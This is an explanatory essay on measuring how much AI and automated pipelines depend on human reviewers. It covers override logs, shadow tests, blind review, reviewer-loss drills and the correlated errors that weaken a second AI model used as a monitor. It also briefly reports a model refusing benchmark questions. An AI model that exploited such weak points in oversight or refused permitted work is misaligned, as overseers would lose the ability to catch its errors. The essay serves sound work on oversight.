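The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had raised the question of training more than 30 years earlier, in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She pointed out that designers who see people as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The people who remain therefore get the difficult cases and less help preparing for them.

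This is why *e* can be 30% in the reviewed cases when it is 1% elsewhere. It is also why progress in automation can make the remaining reviewers look less important than they are, because each time engineers automate another batch of easy cases, the human share of the work falls but the cases left for reviewers become harder on average.

Bainbridge also argued that operators lose their skills if they seldom use them. The automated plants of her day worked partly because the people who monitored them had once run them by hand. She warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. If that applies to the Allegheny hotline, an evaluation soon after the launch would overstate how well screeners would catch errors ten years later. In the formula, *c* would fall even if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

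She described how automatic controls can mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain. At the hotline, human screeners compensated for a fault in the software. They protected many families from its effects, but their good decisions also prevented some of the bad outcomes that might have led the county to find the fault sooner.

### The dispute over Amazon's Just Walk Out

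Companies and their critics sometimes disagree even about how many cases people review. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers without a checkout. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022, against an internal target of fewer than 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

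Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and checked only the small minority of purchases where the software could not determine what someone had bought. It also denied that they watched shoppers live to produce their receipts.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a review. Workers might watch the same kind of video for different purposes. One who labels a recording after the shopper has paid is training the software, while one who settles an uncertain purchase is deciding what to charge. If these workers suddenly left, losing the labels would harm the software gradually, but the store would need another way to settle uncertain purchases and issue receipts that day.

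Neither side published how often workers changed a receipt, so even if they agreed on the number of reviews, readers could not tell how much the system depended on people. If workers reviewed 700 purchases in 1,000 and correctly changed 2% of them, they would fix 14 receipts. If they reviewed only 50 of the 1,000 but correctly changed 40%, they would fix 20, so the system would depend on them slightly more despite far fewer reviews.

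The dispute is also weak evidence that Amazon misjudged its own system. If The Information was right, Amazon had counted the reviews and knew it was missing its target. Shoppers and other outsiders were the most likely to have underestimated the human work.

### Right once, or right every time

Current AI models are much better than the software of 2020, and a company might reasonably think that a model that gets 97% of test questions right needs little checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a score depends on asking each question only once. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants.

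The researchers put every question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 85.8% on the stricter test. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when both had to be right every time, partly because Opus refused to answer some questions.

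If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 attempts in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

These two kinds of error need different checks. Running an inconsistent model again may expose an error by producing a different answer, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, a second run will repeat it. A second model may not help either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A company that replaces a reviewer with another model could therefore keep many of the errors that the reviewer used to catch.

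Individual human raters got 90.8% of these questions right, which was below the best models, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four raters could answer. But people and models tended to fail at different things. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were least accurate in mathematics (76%) and most accurate with images (84%). The models showed the opposite pattern on the final questions, with 98% in mathematics and 83% with images.

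A person who makes more mistakes than a model may still be able to correct it, as with Meta's moderation models. The share of errors caught (*c*) could be high if the model mostly makes errors on tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues did not test this directly, because their raters answered questions themselves rather than reviewing a model's answers. They also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so neither the 97% nor the 85.8% is an estimate of how often a model would fail in ordinary work.

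### Enough people for an ordinary day

An organisation can measure its reviewers' corrections accurately and still employ too few people for an emergency. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and each has a 5% chance of needing a person. If the cases are independent, about 50 will need help in a typical hour, and the number will rarely exceed 70. A manager who employs enough reviewers to handle 70 an hour seems to have a comfortable margin.

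Suppose that in one hour in every hundred, something affects all the cases at once and half of them need help. The long-run average rises only from 50 to 54.5 an hour, but in that hour 500 cases need a person. A manager could review months of averages and see nothing wrong with a limit of 70. The San Francisco blackout and the lockdowns of March 2020 were events of this kind.

Success on a small scale can add to the false confidence. A new robotaxi company with 50 cars might keep five remote agents on duty to cover every part of the city and every kind of problem. If each request takes a minute, they can answer 300 an hour. Even if a power cut leads every car to ask for help three times an hour, that is only 150 requests, and nobody waits. The company then grows to 800 cars but, to save money, has only 20 agents on duty. In the next power cut, the same rule about when to ask for help, which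 worked in every earlier outage, produces 2,400 requests an hour, twice as many as the agents can answer.

Waymo's early confirmation checks at dark traffic lights had a similar history. Engineers have little reason to revisit a check like this while it works, but it becomes more dangerous as the fleet grows. Rules that bypass human review can also outlast their purpose, as when Meta's software was still closing appeals under pandemic policies in 2023.

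### Reviewers who mostly approve

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and rely on reviewers who correct very little. If the people in the first example caught only 5% of the machine's errors and overturned 0.1% of its correct decisions, their net correction would fall from 11,300 to 715. They would still review 50,000 cases, so the reported number of human checks would not change. They would also approve about 98% of the machine's decisions, which someone might take as proof that it was nearly always right, even though 30% of its decisions were wrong.

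Michigan's unemployment agency came close to this when employees applied the same rules as the software to the same data. Reviewers may also follow a machine even when they have better information, which researchers call automation bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research that found that complex tasks and time pressure make this bias worse, and that people resist it better when they have to answer for their decisions. A company that loses half its reviewers and asks the rest to work twice as fast could therefore lose more than half of the corrections its reviewers were making.

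Even careful reviewers can do harm if they check cases the machine rarely gets wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors (*c*) and spoil 2% of correct decisions (*s*) improve the results only where the machine's error rate is above *s*/(*s* + *c*), or about 2.4%. If the company in the example asked them to check another 50,000 cases from the easy group, where the machine is wrong 1% of the time, they would fix 400 errors and create 990. Requiring a person to approve every decision could make this system less accurate, although it might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving people someone to answer their questions.

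Frequent disagreement with the machine is not a sign of good review either. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score for each defendant. The judges overrode low or moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail. A court that counted every override as a corrected error would have recorded these decisions as a benefit of human oversight.

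## Measuring dependence on reviewers before they are lost

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers correct before an emergency. For a sample of cases, it needs the machine's original answer, the reviewer's answer, and an answer it has good reason to trust. Comparing the machine's answers with the trusted ones gives the machine's standalone error rate. Comparing the reviewers' answers with both shows how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones, which are the remaining terms in the net correction formula.

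Four methods can supply these answers while reviewers are still at work.

| Method | Whose decision takes effect | Does the reviewer see the machine's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | The reviewer's | Yes |
| Shadow test | The reviewer's | No |
| Blind review | The original decision, unless the check finds an error | No |
| Random withholding | The machine's, until a later audit | No reviewer sees the case before the audit |

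### Override logs

An override log records each case in which a reviewer changed the machine's decision. Engineers save the machine's answer before anyone can edit it, then save the final decision. Auditors sample both the disagreements and the agreements and work out which decisions were right. Without the audit, the organisation has only an override rate, which is *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *s*. That rate can be low because the machine is accurate or, as in the earlier example, because reviewers approve almost everything.

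A rejection does not always correct a mistake, either. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that developers made with the coding agent Claude Code. Projects rejected 92 of them. Only four of the rejections had a recorded technical cause, such as a bug or a poor design. Five of the rejected pull requests existed only to trigger automated checks, and 59 had no recorded explanation for their rejection.

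Logs can also fail to record informal fixes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages with the option of starting from an AI draft. They started from the draft 58% of the time. A simple log would count each of these replies as an acceptance, but in 57% of them the clinicians used no more than a tenth of the suggested text.

Reviewers may leave no record of their work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, and no recorded human review for 84%. If a developer read a change carefully and accepted it without comment, it would count as having no review. The figures also depend on which projects are included. In projects with both AI-generated and human-written pull requests, 29% of the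 AI-generated ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

### How often people correct AI in real use

Some recent studies do more than count overrides. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors used it for 7,545 notes in two months of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

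The true figure may be higher, because the doctors judged the drafts by reading them. *For the record*, a review of such systems, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. Of the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors left 14.9% unchanged, but the study does not report whether any of those contained serious errors. It therefore gives an estimate of *e* but not of *c*.

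The amount of editing was a poor guide to the number of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists rated 26 drafts and found no significant errors in any of them. Yet in the notes with editing data, they typically changed 34% of the words, about four times the share that the family doctors changed. They may have preferred to write notes in their own way.

An investigator can measure *c* directly by planting an error and counting the reviewers who catch it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5%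 when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. Nearly all the commands could be safe, but the planted commands suggest that many people approve without checking. The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so a low catch rate on one kind of request may not apply to another.

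People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and a log of rejected requests would not include those interruptions.

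Some errors surface only after approval. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 AI-generated pull requests for 30 days after projects had accepted them. A later change looked like a possible fix in 22.9% of cases, and checks by human annotators and a language model confirmed a fix in 4.5%. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.6 times as high for AI-generated changes as for human ones. An approval log would record all of these changes as correct. The 4.5% also leaves out errors that nobody found within a month. The data come mostly from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence of current agents' error rates.

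### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, the machine decides live cases by itself, and the organisation records its decisions without acting on them. Engineers use the model version, thresholds and fallback mode they would use in a machine-only period. They run this setup on every incoming case, including those the machine would normally escalate, and hide the results from the reviewers, who work as usual. Later they compare the machine's decisions with what turned out to be right.

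*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives an example from Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted how long children would stay after each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services. For six months in 2024, the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, then compared them with the actual stays. This prevented the model from influencing the outcomes used to judge it.

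A shadow test covers current cases in their normal proportions and puts nobody at risk from the machine's mistakes. But it doesn't show the consequences of those mistakes. If a coding agent only records that it would delete a file, nobody sees what it would have done next with the file gone. Spammers cannot learn to exploit a weak filter that never takes effect. Organisations run these tests in very different ways, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems, notes a lack of formal guidance for them.

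### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The hospital could check every prediction because every child eventually went home. Often, though, the human's decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. If the judge jailed someone the machine would have released, nobody can know whether the machine was right.

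In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. Suppose 100 people apply and loan officers approve 60. In a shadow test, the machine approves 70 people, 55 whom the officers also approved and 15 whom they turned down. Five of the 55 fail to repay.

Nobody knows what the other 15 borrowers would have done. If all of them had repaid, 5 of the machine's 70 borrowers would have defaulted, or 7%. If none had, 20 would have defaulted, or 29%. An analyst who used only the known outcomes would report 9% (5 of 55) and might not notice that 15 outcomes are missing. A larger sample would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from missing outcomes rather than from chance.

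Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 fail to return. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 70 of 100 and 10 fail to return. The analyst starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 20 that the machine rates riskiest. If 13 of those 20 had failed to return, the remaining 70 include only 5 failures, half as many as under the stricter judge.

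This works only for a machine that is stricter than the most lenient judge. It cannot show what would happen if the machine released people whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard statistical corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of producing an outcome, but if experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no outcomes to learn from.

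In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) propose showing decision-makers the machine's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. People still make every decision. As D'Amour explains, this design can measure how much the recommendation improves or worsens human decisions, but it can only put bounds on how well the machine would do alone.

Content moderation is easier in this respect, because a person can judge a post whether or not the platform removed it. The platform only has to have someone label a random sample of both removed posts and posts left up.

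### Blind review

In blind review, people judge cases without seeing the machine's answer. The organisation draws a random sample of cases, including some that the machine normally decides alone. It hides the machine's score and recommendation, and any other clues to them. For example, if the queue contains only posts the machine flagged, reviewers can guess its answer. Two or three people judge each case separately, and an expert settles any disagreement.

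The result gives the machine's error rate. Comparing the result with the original reviewers' decisions gives *c* and *s*. If the same reviewers do worse when they can see the machine's answer, they are probably deferring to it.

Using ordinary reviews as the correct answers saves money but can overstate a system's accuracy. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system for checking delivery records in which an AI agent supplies reference answers and human auditors still review every case. The paper treats the auditors' decisions as ground truth obtained at no extra cost. But if the auditors see the agent's answer first, they may sometimes defer to it, which would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

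Blind reviewers also make mistakes, which can make a machine seem less accurate than it is. Suppose the machine gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a single blind reviewer gets 10% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 14% of cases, so an organisation that treats the reviewer's answers as correct will estimate the machine's error rate at nearly three times its true value. If it instead uses the majority answer of three such reviewers, whose mistakes are also unrelated to each other's, the estimate falls to 7.5%.

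Real reviewers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared a majority of three reviewers with a single reviewer, using experts' labels as the correct answers. The majority's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. Adding reviewers will not expose a mistake that they all make because they misread the same rule.

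### Withholding review at random

The most direct method is to let the machine's decision stand in a few randomly chosen cases that a reviewer would normally check. The organisation first limits the eligible cases to those in which a mistake, such as hiding a harmless advert for a day, would do little harm and be easy to undo. Software then picks cases at random, so that nobody can steer the difficult ones to a reviewer. Afterwards, auditors check every selected case and reverse the mistakes.

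Suppose the machine decides 900 of these cases alone and reviewers handle another 900 as usual. Auditors who do not know which group a case came from find 270 errors among the unreviewed cases and 67 among the reviewed ones. The error rates are 30% and 7.4%, so reviewers prevent 23 errors per 100 cases, give or take about 3.

Unlike a shadow test, this shows what happens after a mistake takes effect, including complaints and appeals. It also avoids the selective labels problem for eligible cases, because the machine's decision takes effect in a random sample of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance, and the same precaution makes sense here. For example, the organisation could restore review as soon as the audit finds one severe error.

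The main danger is generalising from easy cases. If the organisation excludes every dangerous or irreversible decision, the test cannot show how much those decisions depend on reviewers. A small test also leaves almost all the reviewers' work in place, so it will miss effects that build up slowly, such as a shortage of training labels.

The share of eligible cases varies widely between systems. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by AI agents appeared irreversible. However, a language model classified the actions, and a reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

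### How many cases to check

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

3.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

randomly chosen cases. If the error rate is 30%, about 900 cases will give a margin of 3 percentage points. A margin of 1 point takes about 8,100 cases, since three times the precision needs nine times the sample. At 50 posts an hour, one person could check the smaller sample in 18 hours and the larger one in 162.

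If a sample contains no cases of a rare but severe error, the upper limit on the error's rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. An organisation that checks 3,000 cases and finds no severe errors can rule out only rates above roughly 0.1%. If it handles a million cases a month, it could still be making up to about 1,000 severe errors a month.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If a sample of 900 posts consists of 100 images that each appear nine times, it provides only about as much information as 100 independent cases. The margin of error for a 30% error rate is then about 9 points instead of 3.

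### A small average can hide total dependence

The table shows an invented month in which a platform measures its errors with reviewers in place and estimates how many it would make without them. The last category contains only genuine suicide threats, which the machine never detects in Amharic.

| Category | Language | Severity | Cases | Errors with reviewers | Errors without reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
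| Spam | English | Low | 80,000 | 800 | 880 |
| Nudity | English | Medium | 15,000 | 300 | 330 |
| Harassment | Spanish | Medium | 4,800 | 240 | 288 |
| Suicide threats | Amharic | High | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| All cases | | | 100,000 | 1,350 | 1,698 |

If the platform lost the reviewers, it would go from missing one in 20 suicide threats in Amharic to missing all of them. The overall error rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.70%, an increase that a manager might consider acceptable.

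A simple random sample of 900 cases would probably not reveal this, because it would contain about two of these threats on average, and about one sample in six would contain none. The platform should instead check many cases from each important category, then weight the results by each category's share of the total.

Someone also has to put the cases in the right categories. If the platform relied on the machine's labels, threats the machine failed to recognise might be counted under another heading or not counted. Facebook's software made this kind of mistake in 2020, when it classified self-harm posts as violent and graphic content.

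Splitting the results too finely also makes them unreliable. Taylor and colleagues reported note quality by specialty, but doctors had rated only four notes in obstetrics and gynaecology. Finding no serious error in four notes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. If an organisation tests 100 groups, a few will look unusually bad by chance, so it should recheck those with new cases before acting.

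### When review cannot be withheld

The law sometimes requires a person to take part in a decision. Michigan's ban on purely computer-based fraud findings, for example, would rule out even a brief experiment in which the computer made those findings alone. The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Its Digital Services Act also requires qualified staff to supervise platforms' decisions on user complaints, so an experiment could not remove all human involvement from those decisions.

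Withholding review can be wrong even where it is legal. Medical researchers normally assign patients to treatments at random only when they are unsure which is better, a condition called equipoise. An organisation that pays people to check suicide threats presumably believes the checks prevent harm, so it lacks the uncertainty that would justify withholding them.

Shadow tests can raise the reverse problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that running a model silently complicates equipoise and consent, because it may produce warnings that could help a patient but that no clinician sees. One precaution is to have someone outside the review team watch for severe disagreements and intervene when the model may have detected a danger. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, shadow studies in medicine typically need an ethics board's review,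 though they often qualify for a faster procedure.

For high-stakes decisions, an organisation can rely mostly on blind review and shadow tests. It can also run the machine on old cases with known correct answers, though these may not resemble new ones. In Lai and colleagues' moderation experiment, people wrote rules for when a model could be trusted to act alone. The rules improved the model's precision, but a model trained on a different kind of comment still did worse than simple keyword rules.

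Planted errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, provided that a missed one does no harm. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, because reviewers may catch a crude fake more easily than a plausible mistake. Reviewers may also pay more attention than usual if they learn that a test is under way.

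## Running a reviewer-loss drill on an AI pipeline

A reviewer-loss drill can test how an organisation would cope if most of its reviewers were away for a week, whereas shadow tests and planted errors measure what reviewers correct on an ordinary day. In a drill, the organisation makes some or all reviewers unavailable, within limits set beforehand, and tracks what happens to the cases they would have handled.

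A hypothetical online shop uses a language model to read refund requests, check the order records, and then pay, refuse or escalate each request. The model escalates 800 requests a day. The shop's 12 reviewers can each handle 80 a day, or 960 in total, so they normally have room for another 160.

### Map every point where a person acts

The map should start with the reviewers' queue and include the other tasks people do in the system. They hear customers' appeals, check a weekly sample of decisions to estimate the error rate, supply new examples when the refund policy changes, and have the authority to switch the model off. For each task, the map should list who can do it, who could replace them, and what the software does if nobody is there. If the 12 reviewers also hear appeals and check the sample, losing them stops all three tasks, much as it did at Facebook in 2020.

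Timers are easy to overlook. Michigan's MiDAS system treated a missed deadline as proof of fraud, and a refund system might have a milder rule. Suppose the shop's software closes any request that nobody has opened within 48 hours. This has no effect while reviewers answer on the same day. But if eight of the 12 were absent for five days, the software would close 800 requests unread. The queue would look a third shorter, and a manager might think the team had coped well.

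Financial firms in the European Union already have to draw a map of this kind. Since January 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), a digital resilience law usually called DORA, has required them to map their business functions and the suppliers they depend on, and to assess how a severe disruption would affect them.

### Choose how the reviewers disappear

The table applies five scenarios to the shop, each lasting five days. In the third, only two reviewers can read Polish, and 120 of the 800 daily requests are in Polish. After the five days, everything returns to normal.

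| Scenario | Requests waiting after five days | Further days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of 12 reviewers absent | 2,400 | 15 |
| All 12 absent | 4,000 | 25 |
| Both Polish speakers absent | 600 | 15 |
| All present, but requests double | 3,200 | 20 |
| All present, but they approve whatever the model proposes | 0 | 0 |

Losing the Polish speakers produces the smallest queue of the four, but no Polish-speaking customer gets an answer from a reviewer for five days. The last scenario produces no queue. If the model's proposed answer is wrong in 30% of escalated requests, 1,200 errors go through that week while every measure of speed looks normal. Attentive reviewers who caught 80% of the model's mistakes would have stopped 960 of them.

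The European Union's detailed rules under DORA cover some of these scenarios. Firms must plan and test for the "non-availability of a critical number of staff". They must also consider a service whose quality falls to an unacceptable level, which would cover reviewers who approve everything. The rules are about keeping computer systems running and do not mention people who check an AI model, so a bank could probably satisfy them without running this drill.

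The EU's rules on trading algorithms suggest how large a surge to test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to test their systems at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the shop's busiest day in that period brought 900 escalations, the shop would test 1,800. Even with all 12 reviewers working, it would end the day 840 escalations behind and need more than five days to catch up.

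An emergency can also take reviewers away while adding to their work. During the San Francisco blackout, emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, according to SFMTA. If requests to the shop doubled while it had only four reviewers, 6,400 requests would be waiting after five days, and clearing them would take another 40 days.

### Set the limits before the drill

British financial regulators call such a limit an impact tolerance. A bank must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each one would cause customers intolerable harm, and show that it could stay below that level in a severe but plausible event. The exercise assumes that the disruption has happened, so the bank cannot pass by arguing that it is unlikely.

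The shop might decide that no customer should wait more than two days. With four reviewers who take the oldest requests first, it would break that limit on the fourth day. It therefore has about three days to find replacements or change what the software does with unread requests. The shop can calculate this without leaving the queue unattended.

The limit on errors should depend on how serious they are. A mistaken $15 payment costs the shop little, so the drill could continue until undeserved payments total $1,000. Sending a large refund to a stranger's bank account does serious harm, so a single error of that kind could end the drill. The shop should also name someone who can stop the drill without asking anyone, so that errors don't continue while staff look for the cause, as happened at Knight Capital.

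Software has to enforce any limit that a person would be too slow to enforce. The European Commission's trading rules require firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers this kill switch essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. But the switch works only on pending orders. A shop that pays refunds instantly would have almost nothing to cancel, so it could delay each automatic payment by a day during the drill.

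### What to record

Average waiting times can mislead because they usually cover only finished cases. Suppose the four remaining reviewers take the newest requests first. They answer 320 customers a day within hours, so the average looks excellent, but another 480 customers a day get no answer. The age of the oldest open case reveals the problem, since it reaches five days by the end of the week.

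Unheard appeals need their own count because, as at Instagram in 2020, they leave no reversals in the statistics.

Auditors from outside the review team should check the decisions made during the drill, sort the errors by severity, and find out whether each had already been noticed. Suppose they find 40 errors, and customers, staff and automatic alerts had caught only ten of them. In a real absence, the organisation would probably have known about only a quarter of its mistakes. This share may be the most useful figure from the drill, because an organisation that cannot see its errors will not know when to stop the pipeline.

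The people doing the emergency work should not also have to keep the records, because busy staff leave things out, as San Francisco's did during the blackout. Software could log every case, and an observer could write down what people decided and why.

### What happens to the requests nobody reads

The fallback mode determines who bears the loss when reviewers are missing. Suppose 60% of the shop's escalated requests deserve a refund and the average request is for $50. The table compares five ways of handling the 2,400 requests that the four reviewers cannot reach.

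| Fallback mode | What happens | Who bears the error | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1,440 customers wait for $72,000 they are owed | Customers | Mostly, by paying late |
| Refuse | The same customers are told they will get nothing | Customers | Only if it reopens every refusal |
| Approve | 960 customers receive $48,000 they are not owed | The shop | Rarely |
| Narrow the service | The shop stops accepting some claims, such as those for damaged goods | Customers with those claims | Yes, if it extends their deadlines |
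| Slow intake | The shop accepts a limited number of claims each day | Customers who cannot file yet | Yes, if it extends their deadlines |

Refusing the requests saves no work if the shop intends to correct its mistakes, since someone will still have to read all 2,400. If it waits for appeals instead, it will keep money that belongs to customers who don't complain. Slowing intake mostly moves the queue to where the shop doesn't measure it. The age of the oldest recorded case may stay low while customers wait just as long to submit a claim, so the drill should also count the people turned away.

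A mixture may work better than any single mode. Suppose a quarter of the escalated requests are for less than $20, with an average of $10, and 60% of these also deserve a refund. If the shop approves all of them without review and holds the rest, only 1,400 requests are waiting after five days. If it keeps the rule during the recovery, it can clear these in about four days instead of 15. The undeserved refunds would cost roughly $7,000 over the nine days. The shop would have to limit how many small refunds each customer could claim, because some people would quickly discover the rule.

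Holding a decision can have the same effect as making one. A moderation system that holds a decision about a public post in effect approves the post until someone reads it, unless the system hides the post, which is a temporary removal. For vehicles, Smith argues that engineers should take into account how a car behaves while it waits for help when they classify it. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe condition, it may qualify as level 4, which means that it does not rely on a person to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks a lower level is arguably more appropriate. A drill for a robotaxi company should therefore check where the cars stop as well as how long they wait.

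### Using a second model as the reviewer

Another option is to send the unread requests to a second language model, which is cheap and can begin immediately. Whether this helps depends on how often the second model is right when the first is wrong, and its overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models make errors at rates *p* and *q*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

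*pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as the models fail on more of the same cases.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how correlated the errors of three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were when judging which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

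We can put those figures into the formula for two models that are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases, and the second would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, and the second catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, even though it is right 92% of the time overall.

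The second model is more useful for choosing what people should read than for overruling the first. Because both have the same error rate, letting the second overrule the first would spoil as many correct decisions as it fixed. With these rates, the models would disagree on about 52 of the shop's 800 escalations a day, which four reviewers could easily check. But about 38 mistakes a day would remain where both models made the same wrong decision. The real number would probably be higher, because escalated requests are harder than average.

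Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten automated judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of instruction each. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The ten judges, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three stronger models are equivalent to 1.4.

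Pairing strong models with weaker ones made their errors less alike but did not consistently improve the results. On one set of questions, a majority vote of six strong and five weaker models was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. On a set about safety, the mixed group did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. A shop would have to find out which combination suited its own requests.

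The evidence for choosing a model from another company as a precaution is weak. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine, on true and false statements. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered about as much as the overlap between their errors.

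Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers to each question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would produce 33%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

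Some of this overlap may come from the test questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, and listed disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason. If people disagree about the right answer, both models can be marked wrong for a reasonable judgement. The shop has a similar problem if its refund policy is unclear.

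When no people are available to check anything, a contradiction test can still reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a statement and its opposite separately, knowing that exactly one is true. The shop could ask each model whether a customer is owed a refund and then, in a fresh request, whether the same customer is not owed one. If both models answer yes both times, they have made the same mistake. The test cannot find errors that both models make consistently, so finding no contradictions would not show that the decisions were right.

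The drill should also include a day when the second model is unavailable. If both models come from the same provider, one outage could leave the shop with neither.

### Rehearse on old requests before live ones

The shop can start with last month's escalated requests, for which auditors have already worked out the correct answers. Software replays the requests at their original times, removes the decisions of the reviewers treated as absent, and applies the fallback mode. This shows how the queue would grow and which mistakes would go through, without affecting any customers. The shop can run the same test on the second model and should score it on the requests that the first model got wrong.

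Managers also need to rehearse their response. In a tabletop exercise, someone tells them at nine in the morning that eight reviewers are not coming in, and they talk through what they would do. They may discover that only an absent reviewer knows how to change the fallback mode.

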